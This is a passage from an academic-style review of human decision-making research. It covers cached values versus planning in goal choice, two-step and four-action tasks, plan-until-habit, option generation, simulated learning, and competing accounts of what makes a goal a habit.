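A task in which green usually paid little but occasionally paid well could separate the two explanations. Suppose blue and red are worth 6 points each and green is usually worth 2, so heading for blue or red has a cached value of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. Action 1 then leads to green, which happens to pay 8. This raises the cached value of heading for blue to 5.76, so a player who uses cached values will favor the blue actions. The planner with the changing belief raises the value of green only to 3.2, still well below 6, and now expects the blue actions to lead to green more often. It values the blue actions at 0.64 × 6 + 0.36 × 3.2 = 4.99 and the red ones at 5.44, so it avoids blue.

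Clearer instructions would provide a more direct check. An experimenter could tell participants that the green screen appears for a reason unrelated to their choice, such as bad weather that is equally likely on every route, and make sure they understood. If a reward on green still carried over from action 1 to action 3, misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation. If the effect disappeared, participants in the original experiment were probably planning with a faulty model.

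### What kind of learning produces the effect

Even when participants understand a task, the open-loop routines that Balleine and Dezfouli describe can make their choices look model-free without any model-free learning. In the standard task, a planner could treat "A, then left" as a single unit and carry it out whatever color appears in between. If the unit ends with a picture of money, the planner learns only that this sequence led to money, and repeats it as readily after a rare transition as after a common one.

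Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, tested this explanation by changing the payouts. In the standard task, a player can think of every trial as ending either with money or without it. In their version, the payout ranged from −5 to 5 points, so a player who treated each payout as a separate ending would need to track the probability of each of eleven endings after each of four second-stage choices, or 44 probabilities. Remembering what each path currently pays is much easier, and their simulations showed that a planner that does this no longer looks model-free, even when it uses sequences. In two experiments, participants still showed the model-free pattern, along with signs of planned sequences.

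These results support one of the hybrid's assumptions, that people learn cached values. They don't fully answer Feher da Silva and Hare, because the new version also relied on rare transitions, which participants could misunderstand. Sequences are in any case a poor explanation for the four-action result, because a reward for the sequence "1, then left" should strengthen a sequence that begins with action 1 and should not affect action 3.

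Morris and Cushman assume that model-free learning corresponds to habit, but they acknowledge that other researchers dispute this and that their results would need a new interpretation if the assumption were wrong. The term "habitual goal selection" depends on the same assumption. The critical trials show that a single reward changed later choices, whereas a habit in the older sense builds up with practice and persists after the reward has gone. Testing for that kind of habit requires a different experiment.

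Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, object more broadly that the division between model-based and model-free learning, though useful, can distort the questions researchers ask. They warn against matching these two algorithms to mental processes too confidently. Cached value can explain why a reward on green makes blue more attractive, but other processes could produce the same choices.

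Working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind at once, is a plausible candidate. Anne Collins argued in a talk summarized in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) that some learning from reward doesn't involve values. In her account, people combine a fast working memory, which takes into account whether results were good or bad, with a slower habit process that ignores results. Together, the two can produce behavior that looks like it comes from learned values. In the four-action task, a player might remember "I went for blue and got a reward" and try blue again. This player has a goal and responds to reward, but keeps no running average.

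One way to distinguish a cached value from working memory is to measure how long the effect lasts. In the example with a payout of 7, a single green trial gives blue a lead of 1 point over red. If the player heads for blue five more times and earns the usual 2 points each time, the lead shrinks to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A cached value therefore still reflects the lucky reward after several trials, whereas working memory should lose it once the player has several newer results to remember. Researchers could also ask participants to hold numbers in mind, as in the earlier studies of planning. The results could be difficult to interpret, however, because the extra effort might also make it harder for a player who wants blue to work out that action 3 leads there.

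### What the task leaves out

The goals in these experiments are colored screens, which matter to the player only because points may follow. A full planner might treat blue as a step toward a reward rather than as a goal. This doesn't undermine the test, since the hybrid also chooses goals by the reward that has followed them. But the task is a poor guide to goals that people care about for their own sake or have pursued for years.

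The planning is also very simple. Once the player has chosen blue, the planner's formula reduces to the chance that each available action leads to blue, which in the example is 0.8 for actions 1 and 3 and zero for the other two. The player can remember which actions go with which color and doesn't need to look further ahead. This is far easier than the journalist's problem of working out how to interview a dissident, so the experiments give much better evidence about how people choose goals than about how they plan to reach them.

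With three colors and four actions, choosing a goal by habit also saves almost no effort, since a player could work out the value of every action with four short sums. If people use the hybrid even here, it may be a default that they apply without checking whether they need it. But a task in which full planning is this easy gives little support to the argument that people rely on cached goal values because full planning takes too much effort. Kool and colleagues ask whether people who find planning more effortful are also more likely to choose goals by habit. A study of that question would test the argument more directly.

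The experimenter also has to infer the goal from the action. Someone may press action 1 because they like the symbol or aren't paying attention, without trying to reach blue. Such choices probably make the measured effect smaller, because there is no goal to credit with the reward, so the reward shouldn't affect later choices of action 3. A weak average effect could therefore mean that everyone relies on cached goal values a little, or that some people rely on them heavily while others press buttons without a goal. Asking players to name a color before showing them the available actions would help to separate these cases, though the question might prompt them to think in terms of goals.

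## Other ways in which habit and planning work together

Cushman and Morris's hybrid is one of several ways to combine habit with planning. A person might instead plan which goal to pursue and reach it by habit. They might plan only the next few steps and rely on cached values for later ones, or deliberate only among the options that habit brings to mind. They might also revise their cached values by imagining experiences they haven't had. All four combinations have some experimental support, so a person who shows signs of both habit and planning isn't necessarily choosing goals by habit.

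### Planned goals and habitual routines

*Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) reverses the roles of the hybrid, with planning used to choose the goal and habit to carry out the steps. In its example, a person compares a nearby restaurant with one across the road and decides to cross. This decision starts a practiced routine of walking to the crossing, looking left and stepping out. When the routine ends, the person deliberates again, now about the menu. Practice has stored the routine as a single unit, which the person values by where it leads, without evaluating the steps inside it.

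*Hierarchical Action Control* applies this idea to rats that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. With long training, pressing the lever and going to the food tray may merge into one unit, so that the rat stops evaluating the press separately. Balleine and Dezfouli cite an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues in which devaluing the food had less effect on presses followed directly by a trip to the tray than on presses alone. However, a planner that chooses whole routines should still notice that this one ends in unwanted food. Balleine and Dezfouli answer that the rat misses this if it links the food to the press within the routine rather than to the whole routine. This part of the explanation is difficult to test, because it is hard to tell which link a rat has made except by seeing whether it keeps pressing.

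Dezfouli and Balleine looked for routines in people using a two-step task. The second stage had two slot machines, and both stages used the same two keys, so a player could learn a routine such as "left key, then right key" and use it no matter which machine appeared. Fifteen people played 270 trials each. Their first choices showed the usual mixture of model-free and planned patterns. Cached values and routines can both explain this mixture.

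The second choices were more informative. Suppose a player wins with left and then right, presses left again on the next trial, and reaches the other machine. The win gives the player no reason to press right on this machine, but a player who is repeating the routine will press it anyway. Participants tended to repeat the second key in this situation when they responded within about 0.44 seconds. They did not tend to repeat it after a loss or after changing the first key. Models with routines also fitted the choices better than models that combined planning with cached values. However, the design encouraged routines because the keys never changed places. In earlier versions of the task, the symbols moved from side to side, so a fixed pair of hand movements would have been useless.

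Dezfouli and Balleine concluded that routines were enough to explain the habitual choices in their task. Morris and Cushman tested this in their two 2019 experiments, which used graded payouts to keep planned routines from looking model-free. The 96 participants in the first experiment still showed the model-free pattern in their first choices, and their second choices showed the same sign of routines that Dezfouli and Balleine had found. In the fitted models, model-free values had an average weight of 56% and planned values 44%, close to the mixture in the original two-step study.

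The second experiment, with 197 participants, examined how people choose a routine. Both first choices now had the same 20% chance of leading to a third screen with its own payout. A planner should ignore that payout, since neither choice makes the third screen more likely. After a high payout there, participants were more likely to repeat their first choice, which suggests they used a cached value. But only payouts on the usual screens made them more likely to repeat a whole routine. Morris and Cushman conclude that people chose routines by planning, while cached values influenced their choice of single actions.

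The fitted models support this conclusion less consistently. In the leading model for the first experiment, which had a probability of 0.60, cached values also influenced the choice of routines. A model without routines came second with 0.40. In the second experiment, the model with planned routines came first with a probability above 0.99. Morris and Cushman trust the direct patterns of choice more than the fitted models. They excluded 84 people who said they hadn't believed the instructions about the third screen, but they accept that some of the remaining participants may have expected it to follow whichever action had just led there.

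Unlike the four-action task, neither experiment has two first actions that lead to the same goal, so neither shows whether the cached value belongs to an action or to a goal.

If a person learns before setting out that the restaurant across the road has become terrible, a planner that launches routines eats on this side, whereas the hybrid still crosses the road.

### Planning that stops at cached values

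A person can also plan a few steps ahead and use cached values for everything after that. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this strategy plan-until-habit. With one step of planning, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + max V(s′, a′)]

where R is the reward on the way to the next state and V is the cached value of an action in that state. (Keramati and colleagues also discount later rewards.)

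Suppose a visitor to a city can take a tram, which goes to the market with probability 0.7 and otherwise to the harbor, or a bus with the opposite odds. From earlier visits, the visitor has cached a value of 5 for the market and 2 for the harbor. Planning one step ahead, the visitor values the tram at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1 and the bus at 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9. If the visitor hears that the best café in the market has closed, the tram still looks better, because one step of planning reaches the market but not the café. A visitor who planned two steps could take the closure into account. The strategy is pure habit when the visitor plans no steps, and becomes full planning when the steps reach the end.

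Keramati and colleagues tested this with a three-step task. A player makes two choices and then sees a final screen that may hold a point. The first choice leads to its usual second-stage state 70% of the time. The second choice usually leads to one final screen, but 30% of the time it leads to another that is easier to reach from the other second-stage state. The point stays on one of the four final screens for about five trials and then moves.

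After finding the point, a full planner heads for the same final screen. A player who plans one step heads for the second-stage state that came before it, because that state's cached value has just risen. The table shows how this affects the next first choice.

| Transitions on the trial that earned the point | Full planning | One planned step, then cached values | Cached values for actions |
|---|---|---|---|
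| Both common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Both rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen students had 2 seconds for each choice, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups showed the full-planning pattern, but it was stronger in the group with more time. The hurried group showed more of the one-step pattern after finding a point, though not after missing it. The best-fitting models for both groups combined full planning with plan-until-habit and left out pure habit for the first choice. Plan-until-habit had more weight in the hurried group. Time pressure therefore seems to make people plan fewer steps rather than stop planning, although the size of the effect is uncertain with only fifteen people in each group.

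Keramati and colleagues argue that the hybrid can't explain these results. A player who finds the point should credit the goal they were aiming for and choose it again, so they would repeat their first choice whatever the transitions were, as in the last column of the table.

The argument assumes that the player keeps the same goal for the whole trial. But after a rare first transition, the player might give up on the original goal and aim for a screen that is easier to reach from the new state. If the player does this, and finding the point also raises the new goal's value for the next trial, the player will switch after a rare first transition and repeat after a common one, which is the same pattern that plan-until-habit predicts.

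The four-action task, however, favors the hybrid. A plan-until-habit player, like a full planner, would have no reason to prefer action 3 after action 1 led to green and a reward.

An experimenter could tell the two strategies apart by changing a distant part of the route. The hybrid uses new information about any part of the route but ignores new information about the goal's value. A plan-until-habit player uses both kinds, but only when they concern the next few steps.

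### Options that come to mind

Before people can choose among options, they have to think of some. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that cached value, a record of how good each option has generally been, brings a few options to mind. They propose that people then deliberate among those few by working out how good each would be in the present circumstances.

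Their simulation shows why this could be efficient. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action takes 1 unit and performing one takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action picks the best one but can act only once, while an agent that relies only on cached values can act 41 times but often chooses badly. When cached values were a useful but imperfect guide, agents earned the most by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions.

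To test whether people work this way, Morris and colleagues used a situation in which options that are usually good become unsuitable. They asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid foods that were moist, chewy or full of seeds. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every food that had come to mind and rated how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the restrictions. Among the 185 people in the analysis, 66% of the foods that came to mind scored above the midpoint for general liking, but only 49% did for suitability. Of the foods they chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability. General liking had no clear effect on the final choice.

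In a follow-up with 105 participants, how often people ate a food helped to predict whether it came to mind, but how much they liked it predicted this better. Participants listed the foods from memory, however, and may have forgotten options they rejected at once.

A more controlled set of experiments used the months of the year. Participants first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. The instructions emphasized that the earlier points were irrelevant, but people were still somewhat more likely to think of months that had been worth more. In the first experiment, the fitted trend implies that the odds of thinking of the month worth the most points were about 1.4 times the odds for the month worth the least. The points had no detectable effect on which month people finally chose from those they had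 thought of.

Two results complicate this account. The worst months also came to mind more often than the trend predicted, perhaps because extreme values are memorable. When the months lost people points instead of earning them, Morris and colleagues found no clear tendency to think of the months that lost fewer points. Cached value may bring options to mind mainly when people have learned it from gains.

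The published paper, *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, covers nine experiments with 3,972 people. In the last two, good options were the wrong answers. In one, some participants had to say which dinner they would least want someone to cook for them. If cached value brings options to mind, favorite dishes should come to mind here too. A summary of an earlier draft, *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* by Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), reports that high-value options kept coming to mind even when the task ruled them out. The summary gives no figures, so the dental experiment is firmer evidence that people think of attractive but unsuitable options.

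This combination resembles the hybrid because cached value limits what the person considers, but here the person can still reject a habitual option before pursuing it. Someone who hears that a favorite restaurant has changed its chef might think of it first and then decide against it, whereas under the hybrid they would go there. The two are the same if only one goal comes to mind and the person doesn't question it. In checks of their method, Morris and colleagues found that people listed fewer options when they had less time. Hurried people might therefore choose goals much as they would under the hybrid, even if they deliberate when they have more time.

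The dental experiment is evidence against the hybrid as a complete account of goal choice, because most people immediately adjusted their choice of dinner to an unfamiliar restriction. But the question itself reminded them of the restriction, and the meal was imaginary. Someone who learns of a restriction on Monday may not think to apply it when choosing dinner on Friday.

### Learning from imagined experience

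In all the combinations so far, cached values change only through actual experience. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto tested an alternative called DYNA, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. A DYNA agent chooses by cached value but updates those values from both real and imagined events. Between decisions, it recalls a past situation and action, uses its model of the world to simulate what would follow, and learns from the simulated reward as though it were real.

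Gershman and colleagues designed an experiment in which such learning would lead people to change their choice between two buttons without trying either again. Participants first learned that button A led to a green screen and button B to a blue one. They then chose between A, which paid 2 cents, and B, which paid 1 cent, without going on to the colored screens. Next, they made choices on the colored screens alone and found that green paid 1 or 2 cents, while blue paid 10 or 25. Finally, they chose between A and B again. They had never pressed B and then gone on to earn the money on the blue screen, so ordinary model-free learning would not change their choice. Planning shouldn't change it either, because the last phase paid only for the first choice, and A still paid more. But if participants had been imagining the whole sequence, the cached value of B would have risen.

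In the first experiment, with 119 students, the share of choices for B rose from 12% to 56%. Among participants who had to count tones while learning about the colored screens, it rose only from 11% to 41%. In another experiment, everyone counted tones while learning, and then some participants rested for three minutes while listening to a piano piece by Prokofiev. Those who rested chose B 54% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't. The rest gave them no new information, so they must have processed what they already knew.

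Participants might instead have wrongly believed that the final choices still led to the colored screens, and planned accordingly. If so, counting tones during those choices should have interfered with their planning. It made no detectable difference, even in a version whose instructions stated that later choices wouldn't affect the reward. This makes last-minute planning less likely, but it doesn't show that people gradually adjusted a cached value. Someone could have worked out during the rest that B led to the valuable screen and remembered that conclusion. Gershman and colleagues say that other models could probably produce the same results.

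If simulated experience can train the values of goals as well as actions, it would remove an important weakness of the hybrid. In the earlier example, goal A's value fell from 8 to 2, and the simple hybrid needed four disappointing pursuits before it switched to goal B, worth 5. With simulated training, a person who hears of the drop can imagine those four pursuits instead. Each imagined result lowers A's cached value just as a real one would, so after spending some time thinking, the person chooses B without having made a wasted trip.

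Imagined experience could also lead a person back to a goal they wrongly gave up. In the earlier case, where B improved to 10 but a greedy selector kept choosing A at 8, five imagined pursuits of B would raise its cached value from 5 to about 8.4, and the selector would switch. But the person would first have to hear that B has improved and then think about it, and B may get little attention if valued options come to mind most easily.

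The time between news and choice therefore helps tell the two apart. In the simple hybrid, waiting makes no difference, because only real pursuits change a goal's value. With simulated training, a person who has a quiet hour after hearing the news should drop the goal more readily than one who has to choose immediately or spends the hour on a demanding task. Experiments by Gershman and colleagues show such an effect of time for button presses, but applying it to goals is an extrapolation.

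### Planning a dinner

Someone cooking for a friend might use all these methods in one afternoon. They may choose to cook at home because that has usually gone well. Lamb, curry and risotto come to mind because the cook likes them, and after a little thought the cook rules out lamb because the friend is vegetarian. The cook plans the trip to the market but relies on a general sense that the market has good vegetables. The cook chops the onions by practiced routine. While stirring the risotto, the cook imagines how it would have turned out with better stock, which makes the dish more appealing next time.

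An observer who sees only the finished risotto can't tell which of these methods produced it, but the methods lead to different behavior when something changes. Suppose the cook usually makes lamb and uses only one of them.

| Method | The cook hears that the friend is vegetarian | The cook hears that the usual shop has closed |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Sets out to make lamb anyway | Plans a trip to another shop |
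| Planned goal, habitual routines | Chooses another dish | Plans a different trip, unless the usual routine has already begun |
| Plan-until-habit | Chooses another dish if the planned steps reach the meal | Goes elsewhere if the planned steps reach the shop |
| Cached options, deliberate choice | Thinks of lamb and rejects it | Rejects the usual shop if it comes to mind |
| Hybrid with simulated training | Makes lamb if choosing at once, but drops it after imagining the meal often enough | Plans a trip to another shop |

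Few people would serve lamb to a vegetarian, so the simple hybrid can't describe how people choose when the objection is this obvious. It is more plausible when the new information is easy to overlook, such as a guest's remark last month about eating less salt.

The results would be harder to interpret if the cook combined several methods. A cook who drops the lamb after ten minutes may have compared it with other dishes or may have imagined the meal until its cached value fell. Hurrying the cook wouldn't necessarily show which had happened, because time pressure can reduce how many options people consider, how many steps they plan and how much they simulate. A better experiment would change one of these at a time. For example, the experimenter could give the cook a distracting task between the news and the choice, then leave plenty of time for the choice. If the distraction made the cook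 more likely to stick with lamb, thinking during the interval must have mattered.

Choices alone can never exclude every form of planning. Morris and Cushman point out that a planner who believes that repeating rewarded behavior brings more money could make exactly the same choices as a model-free learner. Reaction times and reports of what came to mind can make some explanations less plausible, but both have limits. A cook who says that only lamb came to mind may have chosen it by habit, or may have briefly considered risotto and forgotten.

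## Whether rewarded goals become habits

Results from the four-action task support the claim that past reward biases people's choice of goals. Calling this bias a habit also implies that it persists and resists change when the goal is no longer rewarded. The bias need not be a habit, because someone who favors blue after a lucky win might still drop it on learning that blue had become worthless.

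To show a goal habit, an experimenter would need to reward a goal for a long time, remove the reward, make sure people know it is gone, and then see which goals they pursue. Sticking with the old goal should also leave people worse off than switching, because those with nothing better to do may keep pursuing it even without a habit. No experiment has yet done all of this, but there is evidence on whether the effects of rewarding a goal outlast the reward, and on whether people can drop a goal when someone tells them to.

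### Rewarding one rule out of three

Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, showed 86 people a field of moving shapes. The shapes were mostly pink or mostly green, mostly circles or mostly crosses, and moved mostly up or mostly down. A polygon in the center signaled whether the rule was to judge color, shape or motion. All three rules used the same two keys, so one key could mean "green" on one trial and "up" on the next. Reward could therefore strengthen a rule without strengthening any particular key press.

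Participants practiced the rules in a two-hour session one to three days before the main session. For each person, the researchers picked one rule at random to be rewarded more often. In the main session, a correct answer had an 85% chance of earning 50 cents under that rule and a 15% chance under the other two. The researchers didn't tell participants which rule paid best. After six blocks of 96 trials, participants took a six-minute break, then completed two more blocks that they knew would pay nothing. The researchers still instructed them to try their hardest.

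While rewards were available, the odds of a correct answer were 1.19 times higher for the well-paid rule, and responses were 0.4% faster. In the unrewarded test, the odds were still 1.15 times higher and responses were 1.7% faster. These differences are small. If a person gets 74% of answers right on the other rules, an odds ratio of 1.15 raises accuracy to about 77%, and a 1.7% speedup shortens a one-second response by about 17 milliseconds.

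Ballard and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to find out what reward had changed. The model treats a decision as accumulating noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. It separates how fast evidence builds up, how much the person requires before answering, and how long the person takes to get started, which includes bringing the rule to mind. Evidence built up faster for the well-paid rule in both phases. In the unrewarded test, people also started sooner on that rule. While money was at stake, they required more evidence for that rule, which Ballard and colleagues interpret as deliberate care. They did not detect this extra care in the test, but the change between phases was not statistically significant.

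A habit should also make it harder to do something else, so the researchers divided the trials into short runs that used only two of the three rules. For example, a participant whose motion rule paid well would judge color alongside motion in some runs and alongside shape in others. In both phases, people were no less accurate on a rule when it shared a run with the well-paid one. They were about 1.5% slower while money was available, but not in the unrewarded test. Ballard and colleagues point out that this slowing might not be a loss of flexibility, because a 15% chance of money may seem less worth the effort next to an 85% chance.

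During the rewarded phase, people switched to the well-paid rule about 2.5% faster than they switched between the two poorly paid rules, but they were no slower to switch away from it. The experiment may have been too small to detect a slight slowdown in switching away, and Ballard and colleagues suggest that an inflexible habit might need months of practice.

The polygon indicated which rule to follow, so participants never chose a goal. The experiment shows how reward affects starting and carrying out a goal that someone else has set. A goal selector with a higher cached value for one rule could explain the faster start. But Ballard and colleagues acknowledge that participants may instead have learned that a certain polygon was worth some effort.

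The lasting advantage might also be a skill. A pianist who was paid to practice one piece will play it better after the payments stop, without feeling an urge to play it when asked for another. Ballard and colleagues found that accuracy did not improve faster under the well-paid rule during the rewarded phase. This counts against one version of the skill explanation, that people got better at seeing the rewarded feature. Mistakes would be a better sign of habit than the lasting advantage is. When the polygon calls for color but color and motion require different keys, a person with a habit of judging motion should tend to press the key for motion.

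### Goals that people fail to drop

In the study by Ballard and colleagues, participants had no reason to resist the rewarded rule, since using it was always correct when the polygon cued it. Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022), in *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, used a task in which participants lost points by sticking with the wrong goal. They recruited 248 people online and analyzed data from 192, after excluding those who did not finish or who seemed to misunderstand the task.

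On each of 160 trials, a participant pressed one of two keys, either of which might produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. Before each choice, the screen showed the current goal. If the goal was to seek reward, gold earned 1 point and black had no effect. If the goal was to avoid punishment, black took away 1 point and gold had no effect. The chance that each key would produce each circle drifted over time, so participants had to keep learning. After every choice, they also saw what the other key would have produced, so they didn't need to try a key just to gain information.

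A planner uses only the circle that matters on the current trial. Someone who does what Sharp and colleagues call *goal perseveration* keeps seeking gold and avoiding black whatever the instruction, and values a key a as

Q(a) = w₁ · P(gold | a) − w₂ · P(black | a)

where P is the estimated chance of each circle and the two weights measure how strongly the person holds on to each goal.

Suppose the left key produces gold with probability 0.7 and black with probability 0.6, while the right key produces them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. A planner seeking reward presses left. A person who seeks gold and also avoids black, giving each goal a weight of 1, values left at 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and right at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. That person presses right and gives up an average of 0.2 points to avoid a harmless black circle.

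Participants planned, but they also kept avoiding black when it was harmless. On trials where the goal had just changed, seeing black after a key press influenced the next choice regardless of the instruction. The effect for gold was about a third as large, and the data were compatible with no effect. Participants also planned more toward reward in the half of the task where reward goals were more common, but made no such adjustment for punishment goals.

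Sharp and colleagues then compared models of all the choices, using a score that falls when a model fits better and rises with each added parameter. The baseline, a tendency to repeat the last key, scored 38,274.

| Added to the model | Further fall in the score |
|---|---|
| Planning for the current goal | 3,901 |
| Letting planning shift with how common each goal is | 176 |
| Cached values for the keys | 897 |
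| Goal perseveration | 244 |

Planning thus accounts for far more of the behavior than goal perseveration does, but the model fits best with both. The researchers also tested a model of a planner who sometimes forgets the current goal and uses the other one. That model fit worse, and the goal stayed on the screen while people decided, so forgetting is a less likely explanation. A model with separate cached values for gold and black, which always treated gold as good and black as bad, also fit worse.

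This behavior resembles the hybrid, because the person uses current knowledge of the keys to pursue a goal that no longer applies. However, the experiment does not show that past reward produced the persistence. In the best-fitting model, each person's weights for keeping the two goals are fixed, so they do not grow as the person avoids more punishments. Sharp and colleagues see goal perseveration as a way for a planner to save effort, since always pursuing both goals removes the need to switch. In their simulations, one agent always avoided black but sought gold only when told to. It was punished no more than a full planner but earned less reward.

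Participants also had good reason to remember black, because the goal changed on about 42% of trials and black would soon lose them points again. A goal habit should persist even when people know that the goal will never return. An experimenter could test this by announcing halfway through that black would never lose them points again, and comparing people who had spent 50 trials avoiding it with people who had spent 500.

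In exploratory analyses, Sharp and colleagues found a link between persistent avoidance and chronic worry, but only after controlling for other symptoms and for the use of other strategies. They call the link preliminary, and its p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.08 under a stricter correction for multiple tests.

### What counts as a habit

Researchers disagree about what a habit is, which affects what would count as a goal habit. Cushman and Morris treat habit as model-free learning. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that model-free learning depends entirely on how rewarding outcomes have been, whereas a habit is supposed to be independent of its outcome. A goal's cached value still follows its true worth, though with a lag.

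Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, propose that habits come from repetition alone. In their model, taking an action strengthens it directly, whatever the outcome. Simulations of the model reproduce the main signs of habit, including insensitivity to outcome devaluation. The idea has a precedent in Thorndike's law of exercise, which held that people tend to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it brought a reward (*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*).

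Their model concerns actions, but a simple version for goals would give each goal a strength H:

H(s, g) ← H(s, g) + α(c − H(s, g))

Here c is 1 for the goal the person has just pursued and 0 for every other goal. The formula does not include reward. With a learning rate of 0.2, one disappointing pursuit of goal A in the earlier example lowers its cached value from 8 to 6.8. If A has a habit strength of 0.8, the same pursuit raises that strength to 0.84. Repeating the pursuit would never end the habit, so the person would have to override it, perhaps by planning.

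Ballard and colleagues' results therefore matter however we define a habit. Participants followed each of the three rules equally often but did better on the rewarded one, so reward must have contributed to the difference. Repetition may still matter for goals that people choose themselves, because they choose a rewarding goal more often and so get more practice choosing it.

Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) argue in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* that habits remain sensitive to how valuable a goal is and how likely the person is to reach it. They argue that habits adjust slowly because people pay less attention to the consequences of a routine. A behavior that continues long after its original goal has gone has probably become attached to another goal. For example, a journalist who keeps seeking interviews that the editor no longer wants may enjoy meeting people. This persistence would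 look like a goal habit to the editor, but it would not be a mistake by the journalist's own standards.

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, defend the opposite view, that a familiar context brings a practiced response to mind without any goal. They cite an experiment in which moviegoers with a strong habit of eating popcorn ate it even when it was stale and they said they disliked it. People with weaker habits ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, and so did people with strong habits when the researchers served it in a meeting room instead. Neither hunger nor liking for the popcorn explained the effect of habit.

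De Houwer had suggested that for regular popcorn eaters, eating popcorn might be a valued part of going to the movies. Wood and colleagues answer that such people should then have rated the stale popcorn more highly. They also object that the goal-driven view is impossible to refute in practice, because its defenders can always propose another goal that nobody measured. Wood and colleagues reanalyzed data that De Houwer's group had collected on action slips, such as walking toward a door that you know is closed, and found separate effects of habits and goals. In a reply, De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) argue that Wood and colleagues dismissed goal-based explanations too easily. They also consider the reanalysis misleading and say that a more detailed one supports their own view.

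The term "goal habit" fits awkwardly with Wood and colleagues' definition of habit. They distinguish habits from goals partly by saying that a habit produces one specific response, while a goal can bring many different means to mind. By this standard, a person who goes to great lengths to reach their usual café by a new route is pursuing a goal. Goal habits could fit the definition only if adopting a goal is itself a response. William James, whom Wood and colleagues quote, thought habit could prompt thoughts and feelings as well as actions. A familiar place might then bring a goal to mind directly, and the person would then plan how to reach it.

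| Account of habit | What builds a goal habit | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Cached value | Reward that follows pursuit of the goal | Enough disappointing pursuits |
| Repetition | Pursuing the goal often, rewarded or not | Repeatedly pursuing something else |
| Slow goal-driven behavior | Routine pursuit with little attention to results | Attention to the results, unless the behavior serves another goal |
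| Cued response | Rewarded repetition in a stable context | A change of context, or deliberate effort to override the response |

An experimenter can test these causes without deciding which of them to call a habit. The objection about unmeasured goals is harder to avoid, because when a person persists with a worthless goal, anyone can suggest a hidden reason for it. The best protection is to measure the likely reasons in advance and to predict both that the person will persist and when they will stop.

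### Persistence as commitment

People may persist with a goal because commitment is useful, even if the goal has never been rewarded. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2026) describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some found out what each goal would require only after choosing, and they tended to stay with their choice even though they had not yet put any work into it. This persistence is hard to explain by sunk costs, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. A goal habit is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because a single choice leaves little time for a habit to form.

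Holton and colleagues give three reasons why commitment can be useful. It saves thought, since a person who has decided to make lasagne can ignore other recipes and concentrate on finding the ingredients. It also protects a decision from passing temptations. Someone who decides in the morning to cook may be tempted by a nearby take-out restaurant in the evening, but they are less likely to notice it if they are already set on lasagne. Finally, a goal can supply motivation when external rewards are distant or absent. A child may work hard for half an hour on a tower of blocks and then happily knock it over.

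In an earlier study by Holton and others, participants made gradual progress toward a goal while receiving news about the value of that goal and its alternatives. They increasingly ignored news about the alternatives, even when they should have switched, but still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed participants were worst at reporting what they had seen about the alternatives. Holton and colleagues suggest that people compare the current goal with a stored standard, such as how well things usually go, and reconsider only when the goal falls below it.

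For example, suppose a person is pursuing goal A, worth 8, and will reconsider only if its value falls below a standard of 4. If goal B rises from 5 to 10, the person continues toward A. If A instead falls to 2, the person reconsiders and switches to B. A selector that uses cached values would not respond to either change until experience updated those values. Continuing toward A after B rises therefore fits either explanation, but continuing after learning that A has fallen favors a goal habit.

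Commitment and habitual goal selection could also work together, with a person adopting a goal because of its cached value and sticking with it to the end out of commitment. Holton and colleagues cite Cushman and Morris's experiments with approval, but list the relationship between pursuing goals and model-free habit as an open question. Commitment should grow when there are many alternatives, information is hard to get or temptations are likely, because it is useful then. But a cached value depends on past rewards, so warning someone about temptations ahead should not change it.

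### Choosing goals for what they teach

People also take up goals that have never been rewarded, and keep pursuing goals after the rewards stop, because they are getting better at something. Molinaro and colleagues argued in 2024 that expected learning progress helps explain which goals people choose. Gershman's similar proposal, that people favor goals likely to turn out better than they currently expect, concerns surprise about reward rather than improvement in ability.

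Suppose someone is learning two juggling tricks. Over the past week, their success rate has risen from 90% to 91% on trick A and from 20% to 40% on trick B. If every success is equally rewarding, A has the higher cached value because the person succeeds at it more often. B has the higher learning progress because it improved by 20 percentage points instead of 1. Once B levels off, a person who cares only about progress will lose interest in it, but a person who has formed a habit of choosing it will keep returning to it.

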